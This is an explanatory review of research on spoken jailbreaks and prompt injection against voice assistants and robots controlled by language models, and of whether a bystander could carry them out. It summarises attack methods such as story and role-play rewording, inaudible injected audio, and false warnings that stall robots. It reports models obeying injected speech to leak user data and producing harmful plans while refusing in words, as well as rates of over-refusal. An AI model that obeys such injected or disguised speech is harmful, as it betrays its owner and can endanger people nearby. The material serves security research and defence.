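# Spoken jailbreaks of voice AI models and language-model-driven robots, and whether a bystander can carry them out

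## How a spoken sentence becomes an answer or a movement

A voice AI model is a program that takes a spoken request and replies, usually aloud. It is built around a large language model, a system trained on large amounts of text to continue and answer text. Robot makers have begun to use the same kind of model to control robots, so that owners can ask for chores in ordinary words. Developers train these models to refuse some requests, such as help with building a weapon. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do something its safety training should make it refuse. Between 2024 and 2026, researchers used speech to jailbreak both voice models and robots. A microphone picks up anyone speaking nearby, which raises the question of whether a bystander could do the same.

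Consumers can already order some of these robots. In October 2025 the robot company 1X opened orders for a $20,000 humanoid. *NEO Home Robot* (Jang, Sleeper and Børnich, 2025) describes it as having a built-in language model and starting chores at the press of a button or on a spoken command. According to the trade outlet The Robot Report, 1X, Figure, Tesla and Agility Robotics have demonstrated robots that turn spoken requests into commands.

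### Two ways to process speech

Suppose someone in a kitchen says "Put the apple in the bowl" while a child is talking and the radio is on.

In a transcribing pipeline, the sound passes through three separately trained programs. A speech recogniser transcribes the words, a language model reads the text and composes a reply, and a synthesiser speaks the reply. *AudioJailbreak* (Chen, Song and colleagues, 2025) lists three drawbacks of this design: delay, mistakes that carry over from one stage to the next, and the loss of everything in the sound except the words. The language model receives only the six words, with no sign of whether the speaker was joking or furious. The speaker's accent affects the text only when it causes transcription errors. If the recogniser also picks up the child, the child's words may appear in the same text with nothing to mark the change of speaker, unless the developer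 has added a stage that separates voices.

A speech-native model takes in the sound directly. In the more common design, an encoder turns the audio into sequences of numbers and an adapter converts them to the language model's internal format. Other designs divide the sound into discrete units, which the model handles like extra words in its vocabulary. In all of these designs, tone, accent and the character of the voice can reach the model. *You Are the Trigger* (2026), a study of hidden triggers tied to a speaker's voice, notes that speaker identity is preserved throughout such a model. It also describes transcribing pipelines as still widely used, because developers can swap their parts and attach them to existing text models.

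A model can keep a cue such as tone of voice without using it in its answer. *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* (Billa, 2026) compared three open speech-native models, answer by answer, with pipelines that joined a speech recogniser to the same language model each one contains. When sorting news stories by topic, the speech-native model Ultravox agreed with its matching pipeline at 0.93, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The three open models scored between 30% and 44% on recognising emotion in television dialogue, even though tone of voice should help with that task. The best pipeline scored 52%, and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash only matched it. Newer models may do better. With background babble as loud as the speaker, Gemini's score on a sentiment test fell by about 10 percentage points, while the pipeline's fell by less than 3.

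Overlapping speech remains hard for both designs. *Who Spoke What When?* (2026) compared systems for transcribing conversations and found that those with a dedicated stage for separating speakers handled overlap best, while general-purpose multimodal models were not yet ready for this task. So a speech-native model in the kitchen may retain both the parent's voice and the child's but still treat the child's words as part of the parent's request.

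Commercial products mix the two designs. OpenAI's *Voice agents*, a guide for developers, describes three arrangements. One is a chained pipeline, which suits developers who want to store the transcript or run policy checks before the language model responds. Another uses a single model to interpret the audio, decide what to do and speak. In the third, GPT-Live, a speech model talks with the user while a separate backend reasons and operates any tools, and the developer's application controls permissions. It is therefore hard to tell, just from the fact that a product talks, where in it a bad request could be stopped.

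### From the sentence to the motors

A phone assistant can only talk, but a robot can also move. A spoken sentence reaches the robot through a microphone in its body or through an app on the owner's phone. The difference matters for strangers because someone standing next to the robot may be nowhere near the phone. The words then go to the planner, the language model that turns a request into a list of movements the robot's software can run. *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (Huang, Karthick V B and colleagues, 2026) divides the rest of the robot into a translation module that converts the plan into executable instructions, the motors and grippers that carry them out, and a feedback loop that returns the outcome to the planner so it can correct itself.

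Google's *Gemini Robotics ER*, the documentation for a planner last updated in July 2026, happens to use the apple as its own example: the request becomes steps to locate, grasp and place. What those steps look like in practice appears in Google's *Task orchestration*, where a simulated arm has to put a blue block in an orange bowl. The developer declares just two functions. One moves the arm to a pair of coordinates, either high above the table or down at its surface, and the other opens or closes the gripper. From these the planner assembles nine calls:

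1. Open the gripper.
2. Move above the block.
3. Go down.
4. Close the gripper.
5. Lift.
6. Move above the bowl.
7. Go down.
8. Open the gripper.
9. Lift.

The planner can call only what is on the declared list. This limits what anyone can talk the robot into doing, but it doesn't guarantee safety, because an arm that can descend to any point on a table can descend onto a hand. Huang and colleagues give the example of a command to move forward, which is harmless in open space but catastrophic near a cliff or a person.

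The list also makes attacks harder. Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues (2024) noted in *Jailbreaking LLM-Controlled Robots* that an existing method for jailbreaking chatbots often led the model to call functions that the robot did not have, so the robot would not move even though the model had complied. Their algorithm, RoboPAIR, adds a check that the robot can run what the model writes.

In the live version of Google's planner, developers stream raw microphone audio into a session that stays open for the length of the task, according to *ストリーミングによるロボット工学*, Google's Japanese-language guide to streaming for robots. Video frames alone do not start a new round of reasoning in that session, but text or audio does. Google's privacy notice requires developers to keep identifiable people out of the surrounding area until those people have been told that the system may collect data such as their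 voices, and have agreed. 1X says that NEO recognises when someone is addressing it, but the company's announcement gives no error rate.

### Three kinds of unwelcome instruction

People often use "jailbreak" for anything that makes an AI system misbehave, so the word covers three different things that need different defences.

A jailbreak gets a model to do something it was trained to refuse. For example, developers might train a reading-club assistant never to reveal the end of a detective novel, but a member gets it to name the murderer by telling it an elaborate story. The only person involved in this jailbreak is the member, who is the assistant's legitimate user.

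A prompt injection is an instruction from someone other than the user that reaches the model along with the material it processes, and that the model obeys. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* also defines it by its source, a third party who is neither the user nor the AI. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) emphasizes the aim, which is to get the model to do something the user did not ask for. For example, suppose a user plays the assistant a cookery programme and asks for a summary. The presenter says that any assistant listening should answer in rhyme, and the assistant gives its summary in rhyme.

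An unauthorised command contains no trick. A visitor says "Put the apple in the bowl", the robot puts the apple in the bowl, and the owner had wanted it left where it was. The request is one the planner should carry out, had the right person made it, so training the model to refuse harmful requests does nothing here. Wang, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *From Acoustic Sensing to Physical Actions*, a survey of voice-driven agents, put this kind of failure into symbols. From the sound x and the context c, the system estimates a speaker ŝ and an addressee d̂, and a policy P returns 1 if that speaker may have operation u performed and 0 if not. Security fails when

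P(ŝ, d̂, u, c) = 1 although P(s\*, d\*, u, c) = 0,

where s\* and d\* are the true speaker and addressee. The system may have mistaken the visitor for the owner, or it may have taken a remark to another guest as a request to itself.

The categories can overlap. A stranger who talks over the owner might add an ordinary command or a jailbreak, and in a model that receives one stream of sound, little separates the user's request from the material around it.

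### Who is doing the talking

The user has the most control of any attacker, because they choose every word and can start again after a refusal. Chen and colleagues call this attacker the strong adversary, and all seven earlier audio attacks in their comparison assumed one. Those experiments bear on what people can get out of their own devices, but were not designed to test what a stranger can do to someone else's.

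The next kind of attacker can add sound to the user's speech. Chen and colleagues' "weak adversary" can only append audio after the user has spoken, without knowing in advance what the user will say. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Piggybacking on Perception*, assume a third party whose sound overlaps with the user's and who has no access to the model's internals or its hidden instructions. They treat every sound in the room except the user's voice as untrusted. "Weak" refers to the adversary's control over the request, not its equipment, as both studies used audio prepared by computer.

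An equipped attacker brings prepared recordings or playback gear and does not need to wait for a user to speak. A bystander is a person near the device, neither its owner nor its current user, who has only a voice. *RIPA* (2026), a study of robots controlled by language models, describes a similar adversary, who speaks a malicious command near the robot.

Much of the robotics literature instead sorts attackers by what they know about the system. Robey and colleagues call an attack "white-box" if the attacker can see the whole system, "gray-box" if the attacker can see only part of it, and "black-box" if the attacker can only send it queries. The robot dog in their black-box test accepted only voice queries. An owner speaking to a robot at home has the same black-box access that a bystander might have, so calling an attack "black-box" doesn't establish whether the robot would respond to a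 stranger.

### Four things that must all happen

For a bystander's words to do damage, the microphone has to pick them up well enough for the system to make them out (heard, H). The system has to take them as a command meant for it, from someone it will obey (accepted, A). The model has to go along with the request (complied with, C), and the machine has to perform it (executed, E). The chance of the whole chain is

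P(H, A, C, E) = P(H) × P(A | H) × P(C | H, A) × P(E | H, A, C).

The upright bar means "given that", so the third term is the chance that the model complies once the system has heard and accepted the words. Distance and noise mainly affect the first term. A wake word or speaker verification, which checks whether a voice matches an enrolled person's, affects the second. Refusal training affects the third, and the list of functions and the robot's physical limits affect the fourth. Harm can be even less likely than a completed movement, because the movement hurts someone only if they are in the way.

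A high success rate at one step does not establish how often the whole attack succeeds. Suppose the microphone picks up a stranger's words half the time, the system accepts one in five of those utterances as a command, the jailbreak works on 90% of the accepted commands, and the robot can execute 60% of what the model agrees to. The attack would then succeed about 5% of the time (0.5 × 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.6). That figure would be 90% if every step except the jailbreak were certain to succeed, and zero if the robot ignored everyone but its owner.

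A low success rate for one step is more informative than a high one, because the chance that the whole attack succeeds can't exceed the chance of its least likely step. One reliable barrier therefore protects the whole chain, provided that it was measured under the same conditions. Repeated tries still raise the chance of success. At 5.4% per try, ten independent tries would give a 43% chance of at least one success. But tries are seldom independent. A robot that rejects a stranger's voice once, for example, will probably reject it again.

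The four numbers also cannot be taken from different papers and multiplied. A long, elaborate jailbreak may raise the chance of compliance but lower the chance that a microphone across the room catches it intact. *RIPA* used synthesised speech and kept the transcription fixed across runs, which sensibly isolates the language model's behaviour but leaves the first of the four numbers unmeasured. Liu and colleagues recorded which tools their models tried to use in a sandbox, and warn that such records do not prove that a real product would execute the same action. Wang and colleagues note that few studies have followed a voice-driven agent from end to end.

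Huang and colleagues describe cases in which, at the third step, a language model refuses a command in words but still produces the harmful plan in executable form. Tests of whether a robot complies therefore have to check the function calls as well as the reply.

### Two rates

Most experiments report an attack success rate:

attack success rate = successful attempts ÷ all attempts.

Feng, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models*, use another language model to mark each response 1 if it is unsafe and 0 if it is not. The attack success rate is the average of these marks. For some attacks, they tried several versions of each request and counted a success if any version worked, which gives a higher figure than counting every try separately.

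A system can drive this rate to zero by refusing everything, so a second measure has to go with it:

benign refusal rate = harmless requests refused ÷ all harmless requests made.

Across ten open speech models with no added defence, Feng and colleagues found that attacks succeeded 24.5% of the time on average, and the models refused 17.1% of harmless requests. A filter placed in front of the model lowered attack success to 16.5% but raised refusals of harmless requests to 30.7%. A written instruction to be careful lowered attack success to 6.4%, but the models then refused 46.1% of harmless requests, a rate at which people would soon stop using a household robot.

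## Three answers to whether anyone within earshot is an attacker

Papers on spoken attacks seldom cover bystanders at length. The relevant material is mostly in the description of what the attacker can do or in the limitations at the end. It supports three answers. The first is that being within earshot is enough, so anyone the microphone can pick up is a potential attacker. The second is that it is rarely enough, because the attackers in most experiments had something a passer-by lacks. The third is that the jailbreak is irrelevant, because a machine that obeys speech without identifying the speaker can go wrong in response to ordinary words. Some papers contain good arguments for more than one answer.

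### Earshot is enough

No single paper makes this whole case, but two come close. Liu and colleagues point out that an attacker who hides an instruction in a document or picture needs someone to upload or open it, while a microphone that stays on takes in whatever people say around it. They call audio interfaces "passive, omnidirectional sensors". Their attacker does not have to wake the device, because the user has already woken it and is talking to it. *AudioJailbreak*, by Chen and colleagues, raises the same possibility for humanoid robots, since one that wakes only for its owner might still take in what someone else adds once it is awake.

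The other paper, Nima Dorzhiev's *RIPA*, applies the idea to robots. It treats everything that arrives through the robot's sensors as untrusted and assumes that the robot's software does not authenticate it. In Dorzhiev's set-up, transcripts of spoken commands and text that the camera reads off objects reach the planner through the same message stream. The planner receives only the words of a spoken command, with nothing to authenticate the speaker.

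The system need not transcribe the words accurately, either. In one of Dorzhiev's tests, the speech recogniser badly garbled the attack, but the planner still carried out the intended command. Mumbling or background noise therefore may not provide protection. Liu and colleagues also found that the models best at following their users tended to be the most susceptible to injected speech, so better speech understanding may make the problem worse.

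There is also some evidence from products. Liu and colleagues got the assistant on a commercial smartphone to send the user's live location to another phone while the user was talking to it about something else. In *Skynet Starter Kit*, a talk at the Chaos Communication Congress hacker conference in December 2025, Qu and two co-presenters described jailbreaking the AI agent on a Unitree humanoid robot with "a single spoken/text sentence" and then gaining full control of the robot's computer. According to heise's *39C3*, a news report of the talk, the robot uses one of ChatGPT's language models to interpret voice commands and turn them into actions, and the presenters said that Unitree had sold more than 50,000 of these robots. If one sentence is enough, the attack takes hardly any preparation, because anybody can memorise a sentence.

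The evidence is weaker than the argument, though. Liu and colleagues processed their audio because they considered plain synthetic speech too easy to notice and ineffective in complicated surroundings. Their smartphone attack used a high-frequency signal that no human voice could produce. Dorzhiev's robot existed only in simulation, without the filters a commercial service might add. The term "spoken/text" does not show whether Qu and the others spoke or typed their sentence, or whether the robot would have accepted it from someone other than its user.

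### Earshot is rarely enough

This answer comes from researchers' criticisms of other people's experiments and from the conditions they attach to their own. Its best source is *AudioJailbreak*, in which Chen and colleagues object that earlier audio jailbreaks "exclusively focused" on an attacker with full control of the user's prompt. They point out that a stranger does not know what the user is about to say or when they will stop. The stranger's sound also has to survive echoes and distortion on its way to the microphone, and the victim is in the room and may notice it. Someone attacking their own assistant has none of these problems, which is presumably why most earlier researchers did not try to solve them.

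*Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection*, by a different group (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), draws the distinction more bluntly, saying that in audio jailbreaks "the adversary acts as the user". The attacker in this paper is instead a third party who tampers with audio that the user gives to the assistant, such as a meeting recording or a music clip. The attack got commercial voice agents from Mistral AI and Microsoft to take actions the user had not requested, including emailing out the user's information. The result is serious, but the attacker must be able to alter the recording and must have the internals of a suitable model to compute the alteration, and a guest in the living room has neither.

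The two groups also disagree about how much access *AudioJailbreak* requires. Chen, Wang and colleagues list it among the attacks that need full access to the user's spoken instruction. The weak adversary in *AudioJailbreak*, who adds sound only after the user has finished speaking, is meant to work without that access. Liu and colleagues accept the weak adversary as a separate case, but point out that this attacker never has to compete with a user who is still talking.

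An attacker without the user's cooperation usually needs equipment. The scenarios in *AudioJailbreak* include a household member who plays a recording after someone else's request, and a person with a portable loudspeaker beside a public information kiosk. *Sirens' Whisper* (2026) assumes an attacker with no direct access to the device or its user, who uses ordinary loudspeakers nearby to play sound that people cannot hear. The attacker prepares the sound in advance on a substitute model whose internals they can inspect. The paper describes conventional jailbreaks as infeasible for this attacker. It also limits the attacker to one query, because a long exchange would be impractical and more likely to be detected.

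Chen and colleagues had a speech synthesiser read out well-known text jailbreaks, which is close to a bystander reciting one found online. Most of them failed on speech-native models. Some were too long, since certain models accept only about 30 seconds of sound, and one relied partly on special symbols such as punctuation, which a synthesiser cannot pronounce. But on most of the models tested, a plain harmful request worked better when spoken than when typed, and on the speech-native models it generally worked better than the elaborate jailbreaks did. This supports the view that a bystander can be an attacker, because a bystander can certainly speak a plain request.

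For robots, the answer depends largely on which results came from speech and which came from other kinds of hacking. *BadRobot*, which jailbroke robot arms, describes its method as "typical voice-based user-system interactions", so the speaker was in the user's position. The headline of Choi's article on RoboPAIR, *It's Surprisingly Easy to Jailbreak LLM-Driven Robots*, doesn't identify who did the jailbreaking. If speech reaches a robot through an app, a stranger would also need the owner's phone.

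The Unitree robot shows how easily a software hack can be mistaken for a spoken attack. According to heise, the presenters at the Chaos Communication Congress altered the robot's control software and then also made it punch a test dummy on hearing a codeword, which only triggered what they had installed. *Robots Can Be Hacked in Minutes, Chinese Cybersecurity Experts Warn* (Qiao, 2025) describes a Unitree humanoid rushing at a reporter and swinging its fist. Qu had taken control of it remotely, and one of his colleagues explained that such an attack then bypasses the official controller to drive the motors directly. Nothing in Qiao's account suggests that anyone used speech to make the robot attack.

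This is a good argument against reading too much into the demonstrations, but it does not show that bystanders are harmless. If nobody has tested an unaided voice on a product, its owner has no reason to be confident either way. The need for equipment may not be much of a barrier. In *Semantic Denial of Service in LLM-Controlled Robots*, Steinberg and Gal (2026) imagine a five-dollar loudspeaker behind a warehouse shelf, and almost everyone already carries a phone that can play a recording.

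### The jailbreak is beside the point

Steinberg and Gal think the usual worry about robots has the threat backwards, because an attacker can take advantage of behavior that developers want. Developers train the planner to refuse harmful instructions, hoping this will protect the robot from manipulation, but they also want it to respond to warnings. An attacker can therefore stop the robot's work with a short false report of danger. This doesn't require bypassing safety training or exploiting a bug, because the planner is doing what its owner would want if the warning were true.

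This is difficult to fix by instructing the planner. Telling it to distrust all speech would also make it ignore someone shouting that a child has walked up to the arm. Telling it to obey only registered voices doesn't help if it receives only a transcript, because the text doesn't prove who spoke. Steinberg and Gal therefore want the voice to be checked before the speech is transcribed.

Their example is a slightly awkward fit for an argument about authority. The owner can decide who may give most commands, but people generally want a robot to stop when warned by anyone who sees a danger, even a stranger. A perfect record of who was speaking would help trace a hoaxer afterwards, but the robot would still have to decide whether to act on a stranger's warning.

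Steinberg and Gal used a simulated household robot and gave the models written text labelled as audio, so they did not test whether a real microphone would pick up the words. They studied only attacks that make the robot stop or stall, and they acknowledge that someone close enough to speak to a robot could also unplug it or stand in its way. An attacker could disrupt many robots at once by compromising an online transcription service, which they consider the most scalable version of the attack, but that attacker would not be a bystander.

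Wang and colleagues argue more generally that hearing a sentence correctly does not establish who said it, to whom, or with what authority. Identifying the speaker isn't enough either, since a machine may recognise a child's voice and still need a rule about what the child may ask for. They call a model's refusal "not an adequate proxy for agent safety". A test that records only refusals would miss an unauthorised command. They want evaluations to record separately what the system perceived, which instruction it accepted, what action it proposed, whether it authorised that action, what it executed and what happened as a result.

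*From Intent to Action* (2026), a benchmark for voice commands in cars, shows what a test of authority looks like. Each test case gives the model a command, the role of the speaker (such as driver, passenger or child), the state of the vehicle and the tools available. The model has to choose whether to execute the command, ask for confirmation or leave the matter to manual control, among other responses. Suppose someone asks the car to open a door. The right response may depend on whether the driver is asking while parked or a child is asking on the motorway, although the words are identical. The benchmark's main safety error, called False Execute, occurs when

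ŷ = EXECUTE although y\* ≠ EXECUTE,

where ŷ is the model's decision and y\* is the correct one. No jailbreak has to come into it.

The benchmark also skips the hardest part by assuming that other components give the model an accurate transcript, the speaker's role, whether the speaker has been authenticated and whether the sound might be a replayed recording. A good score would show that a model can apply rules about who may do what, but not that a car can recognise the child's voice from the back seat with the windows down.

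### What the three answers have in common

All three papers treat it as a mistake to give every voice in the room the same authority as the owner's, and they propose protections outside the model's judgement. Liu and colleagues separate overlapping voices and compare them before anything reaches the agent. *RIPA* calls for defences earlier in the pipeline, and Steinberg and Gal suggest voice checks, hardware interlocks or a separate safety classifier.

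Liu and colleagues, who supply much of the case that being within earshot is enough for an attack, also criticise "User-as-Attacker" studies for the same reason as the sceptics do. Both sides want experiments in which the attacker is a third party, but they disagree about what those experiments would show if the attacker could only speak.

### Five points on which they part

Whether a model refuses spoken requests matters most to the first two answers. If speech by itself makes a model more compliant, a stranger needs no special skill. Chen and colleagues offer some support for this, but they tested only a few open models, and the finding may not hold for home voice assistants. People who give the third answer, that the jailbreak is beside the point, think even perfect refusal would leave a large security gap.

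Liu and colleagues tested transmission across a room at different distances and angles. They describe their results as "realistic lower bounds" on what attackers can do, but caution against generalising from the few devices they used. Wang and colleagues, looking across many studies, find that attacks transfer inconsistently to physical settings and depend on the room, the device and the distance. Both assessments mainly concern prepared audio. An ordinary voice might do worse because nobody has optimised it to get through, or better because speech systems are built to understand ordinary voices.

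The dispute over physical execution is partly about what counts as harm. A robot that freezes in a warehouse costs its owner money, but evidence that an attacker can cause this does not establish that an attacker can make a robot drive into someone. An attacker who gains control of a robot's computer may then be able to move its limbs, but is no longer relying on speech, so this does not establish that a spoken attack can injure someone either.

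A stranger doesn't need a jailbreak if an ordinary command is dangerous enough. Planners can refuse an openly violent request, but it is harder to refuse one as ordinary as "go forward". If requests for most dangerous movements sound innocent, jailbreaks are a minor part of the problem.

The researchers most worried about open microphones disagree about whether a defence should rely on recognising the speaker. Steinberg and Gal recommend checking voiceprints before the words reach the planner. Liu and colleagues designed their defence to work without enrolled voices, because many devices serve several people or passing users and because attackers can imitate a voice. A voice check that worked reliably in ordinary homes would change the argument more than any other finding, since it would block a stranger's everyday commands as well as their jailbreaks, though it would still need an exception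 for warnings.

Different findings on these points would count against each answer:

| Point | Against "earshot is enough" | Against "earshot is rarely enough" | Against "the jailbreak is beside the point" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal of spoken requests | Models reliably turn down harmful requests that someone simply says aloud. | Models often grant a harmful request that someone says once, in plain words. | Refusal training prevents most of the harm that strangers' requests could do. |
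| Transmission across a room | Ordinary voices seldom get through from a distance or while the owner is talking. | An unaided voice works about as well as prepared audio. | Microphones pick up so little of what strangers say that the machine rarely has to tell voices apart. |
| Physical execution | The robot's function list and physical limits block harmful movements that the planner has agreed to. | A robot on sale makes a harmful movement because a stranger spoke to it, without the owner's app or altered software. | Strangers' ordinary commands cause only nuisance, while jailbreaks cause injuries. |
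| Need for any jailbreak | Harm requires a jailbreak too long or too strange for a person to say. | Strangers can do harm with everyday commands that take no preparation. | Planners recognise when an ordinary command would be dangerous and decline it. |
| Knowledge of the speaker | Devices in ordinary homes reliably ignore voices they do not know. | Devices on sale take commands from anyone who speaks to them. | Machines that know who is speaking, and what that person may do, still fall to jailbreaks. |

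## Whether voice models refuse spoken requests less reliably than typed ones

A speech-native model usually starts as a text model that already refuses harmful requests. Its developers then train it further to take in sound, and this training may weaken its refusals. If it does, a stranger could get a harmful answer simply by asking aloud. In all the experiments in this section, the researcher acts as the user, so the experiments measure only how often a model complies.

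Some open models lose most of their refusals when requests are spoken instead of typed, others barely change, and a few comply less often, sometimes because they understand speech badly. In most tests, the commercial models of 2024 and 2025 refused plain spoken requests almost as reliably as typed ones. They refused disguised requests much less reliably, and some evidence suggests that speech made this worse.

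### The first tests, in 2024

When OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, people could use its new voice mode only through the ChatGPT app. Shen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Voice Jailbreak Attacks Against GPT-4o*, therefore tested it by playing synthetic speech from a laptop to a phone about 10 cm away in a quiet room. They asked 30 questions that OpenAI's policies forbid the model to answer, five in each of six areas. GPT-4o answered seven of the 30 (23.3%) in each of the three voices they tried. It answered none of the questions about illegal activity or invading privacy, but answered two of the five about hate speech and two of the five about physical harm.

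Shen and colleagues then had the synthesiser read out five jailbreak texts that had worked well on OpenAI's earlier text models. These succeeded 3.3% of the time, less often than the plain questions. They took 171 seconds to read on average, and GPT-4o sometimes treated a pause as the end of the request and replied before the forbidden question arrived. Most of the texts drew a refusal even when they ended by asking what one plus one is, so the model or a filter probably recognised the wording. Short fictional stories, told in two turns, succeeded 77.8% of the time, and a person could easily tell such a story aloud. But Shen and colleagues did not type the same questions and stories into GPT-4o, so their results don't show whether speech made a difference.

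*Unveiling the Safety of GPT-4o* (2024) compared spoken and typed requests in a small test constrained by the app's usage limit. Plain harmful requests failed when spoken. Two automated jailbreak methods that had worked when typed also failed when spoken, and two others succeeded slightly less often.

OpenAI's own figures were similar. For the *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), the company converted its written safety tests into speech and ran a text classifier on transcripts of the spoken replies. The model avoided unsafe output in 99% of the typed tests and 100% of the spoken ones, after rounding. It wrongly refused 9% of harmless requests when they were spoken and 11% when they were typed. This is good evidence against a large gap on plain requests, at least on OpenAI's test set. The much higher compliance in Shen and colleagues' test may come from their choice of questions or a different standard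 for what counts as harmful.

Open models did far worse. In *Audio Is the Achilles' Heel*, Yang, Qu and colleagues (2024) put 350 harmful questions to four open models and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, five times each. They reported that the open models gave a harmful answer in at least one of the five tries for an average of 69.1% of spoken questions. When each try is counted separately, the rate was 51.4% for spoken questions and 35.9% for the same questions typed with a matching instruction.

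Two models account for most of that gap. Qwen-Audio gave harmful answers to 19.5% of typed attempts and 56.7% of spoken ones, and its successor, Qwen2-Audio, to 10.9% and 28.1%. The other two, both versions of a model called SALMONN, already gave harmful answers to at least half of the typed attempts. Gemini gave them to 0.1% of typed attempts and 0.4% of spoken ones.

Yang and colleagues plotted the models' internal representations of harmful and harmless questions to see what had changed. In Qwen-Audio, the two kinds formed fairly distinct groups when typed but mixed together when spoken. Training on audio had also weakened the model's refusals of typed requests. Qwen-Audio gave harmful answers to 7.5% of plainly typed attempts, compared with 2.2% for the text model inside it.

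However, each recording in these tests came with a typed line asking the model for detailed steps, which someone across the room could not have supplied. The paper's most striking result, a jailbreak that succeeded 70.7% of the time on Gemini 1.5 Pro, also required typing because it split the request between a recording and text.

Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, tested how often a persistent attacker could get voice models to answer harmful requests. They recorded people speaking 159 such requests, randomly altered the sound of the recordings, and sent up to 7,200 versions of each until one got a harmful answer. They succeeded on 59% of requests with Gemini 1.5 Pro, 71% with Gemini 1.5 Flash, 71% with GPT-4o's Realtime service and 87% with DiVA, an open model. They had switched off Gemini's optional safety filter because they assumed an attacker would, and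 they counted an incomplete answer as a success if it contained relevant information.

Even with this many tries, spoken attacks were not consistently more successful than typed ones. The attack success rate for Gemini 1.5 Pro was ten percentage points higher with audio than with text, but for GPT-4o it was 71% with audio and 87% with text. The comparison is rough because changing a sentence's spelling is quite different from changing its sound.

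### The same requests, typed and spoken

In 2025, researchers built larger collections of requests that allow a more direct comparison. Peng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *JALMBench*, gave 246 harmful requests to 12 models, both in writing and in synthetic speech. On average, the models complied with 17.0% of typed requests and 21.5% of spoken ones.

Four models have a large effect on these averages. LLaMA-Omni rose from 9.6% typed to 58.9% spoken and VITA-1.0 from 12.6% to 41.5%, so both refused less often when the request was spoken. Spirit LM fell from 56.1% to 27.2% and SpeechGPT from 29.8% to 20.7%, which Peng and colleagues attribute to poor understanding of speech. On a spoken four-option multiple-choice test, SpeechGPT got 3.3% right and Spirit LM 9.7%, and a model that can't follow a question is unlikely to give a dangerous answer to it. Without these four models, the averages are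 12.1% typed and 13.7% spoken.

Both commercial models complied slightly more often with spoken requests than with typed ones. GPT-4o's compliance rose from 0.8% (2 of 246 requests) to 3.3% (8), and Gemini 2.0 Flash's rose from 4.1% (10) to 5.7% (14). Speech may make these models more likely to comply, but a handful of borderline answers could account for the increases.

Peng and colleagues also tested whether synthetic speech gives the same results as human speech. Three men and three women recorded all 246 requests, and the average result was within a percentage point of the synthetic voice's. Accents made little difference. Translating the requests into other languages lowered average compliance, perhaps because the models had less training in those languages. The close match between human and synthetic voices is some reason to apply the other studies' results to real speakers, setting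 aside any effect of the room and microphone on the sound.

Results for disguised requests were mixed. Peng and colleagues tested four established ways of rewording a harmful request. Averaged over all 12 models, two of the four methods worked worse aloud than in writing, but on GPT-4o and Gemini all four worked better aloud. One method, which sets the request inside a story, had a success rate of 2.0% in writing and 24.8% aloud on GPT-4o, and 15.0% in writing and 31.7% aloud on Gemini.

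Song, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Audio Jailbreak*, found the opposite for the same two families of models. They turned 1,495 written jailbreaks into speech for their benchmark, AJailBench, and tested seven models. Attacks on GPT-4o succeeded 31.7% of the time in writing and 19.0% in speech, while attacks on Gemini succeeded 67.2% of the time in writing and 54.8% in speech. They concluded that adding audio had not compromised the models' safety training.

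Part of that difference may come from how the researchers chose the jailbreaks. They kept only texts that had already passed the filters of ChatGPT's text models, which favours the written versions. They also counted any reply without a stock refusal phrase as a success, so a confused answer could count as a jailbreak. This scoring probably did not create the pattern, because a language model judging whether the replies broke policy also found fewer violations in speech for both GPT-4o and Gemini.

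The scoring matters more in their second experiment, in which an automated search altered the recordings to make refusals less likely. All five models tested refused less often, but the share of replies judged to break policy also fell for all five, from 35.0% to 24.9% for GPT-4o. Many of the altered recordings may have confused the models without producing harmful replies.

*Now You Hear Me* (Yu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) compares typed requests, already wrapped in a story, with the same requests read by a synthesiser in five tones of voice, such as authoritative or warm. With the most successful tone, GPT-4o complied more often with speech than with text on all three sets of requests, by 12 to 27 percentage points. Gemini 2.0 Flash also complied more often with speech, by up to 13 points, while the open model Qwen2.5-Omni complied less often on all three sets. Reporting only the best of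 five tones favours speech, because the typed requests had no comparable choice of versions. Still, a bystander can sound confident or friendly without any equipment, so this result is more relevant to them than one that depends on computed noise.

The table gives the main comparisons between typed and spoken requests. Where a study used several sets of requests, it shows the range.

| Model | Study | Kind of request | Typed | Spoken |
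|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Peng and colleagues | Plain | 0.8% | 3.3% |
| GPT-4o | Song and colleagues | Known jailbreaks | 31.7% | 19.0% |
| GPT-4o | Yu and colleagues | Story | 40.0–44.4% | 55.0–66.7% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Peng and colleagues | Plain | 4.1% | 5.7% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Song and colleagues | Known jailbreaks | 67.2% | 54.8% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Yu and colleagues | Story | 73.0–86.2% | 86.0–88.7% |
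| Qwen2-Audio | Peng and colleagues | Plain | 6.9% | 7.3% |
| Qwen2-Audio | Song and colleagues | Known jailbreaks | 64.8% | 55.2% |
| LLaMA-Omni | Peng and colleagues | Plain | 9.6% | 58.9% |
| LLaMA-Omni | Song and colleagues | Known jailbreaks | 67.7% | 85.2% |

LLaMA-Omni is the only model in the table that refused spoken requests less reliably than typed ones in every comparison. For the other models, the wording of the request affected refusals far more than whether the researchers typed or spoke it.

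### Ten open models in 2026

In May 2026, Feng and colleagues tested ten newer open models on 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests, all in synthetic speech. The models complied with 7.1% of the harmful requests when simply asked. That is well below the averages from 2024 and 2025, but the requests and judges were different, so the drop may not mean that open models have improved.

Three models produced most of the harmful answers. Nvidia's Audio Flamingo 3 complied with 22 of the 100 plain requests, Mistral's Voxtral Small with 19 and MiDashengLM with 13. Two others, Fun-Audio-Chat and Alibaba's Qwen3-Omni, refused all 100. Feng and colleagues didn't compare these with typed requests, so the test can't show how much of this compliance was due to speech.

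A language model then reworded each request in three ways. The average attack success rate rose to 17.6% when the rewording pressed the voice model to ignore its rules, to 16.5% when it placed the request among harmless tasks, and to 37.6% when it gave the model a role to play.

How often a model refused plain requests did not reliably predict how often it would refuse role-play versions. Qwen3-Omni refused every plain request but complied with 45% of the role-play versions. Audio Flamingo 3 did worst on plain requests, but role-play attacks succeeded against it only 5% of the time. Voxtral Small did poorly on both and complied with 86% of the role-play versions.

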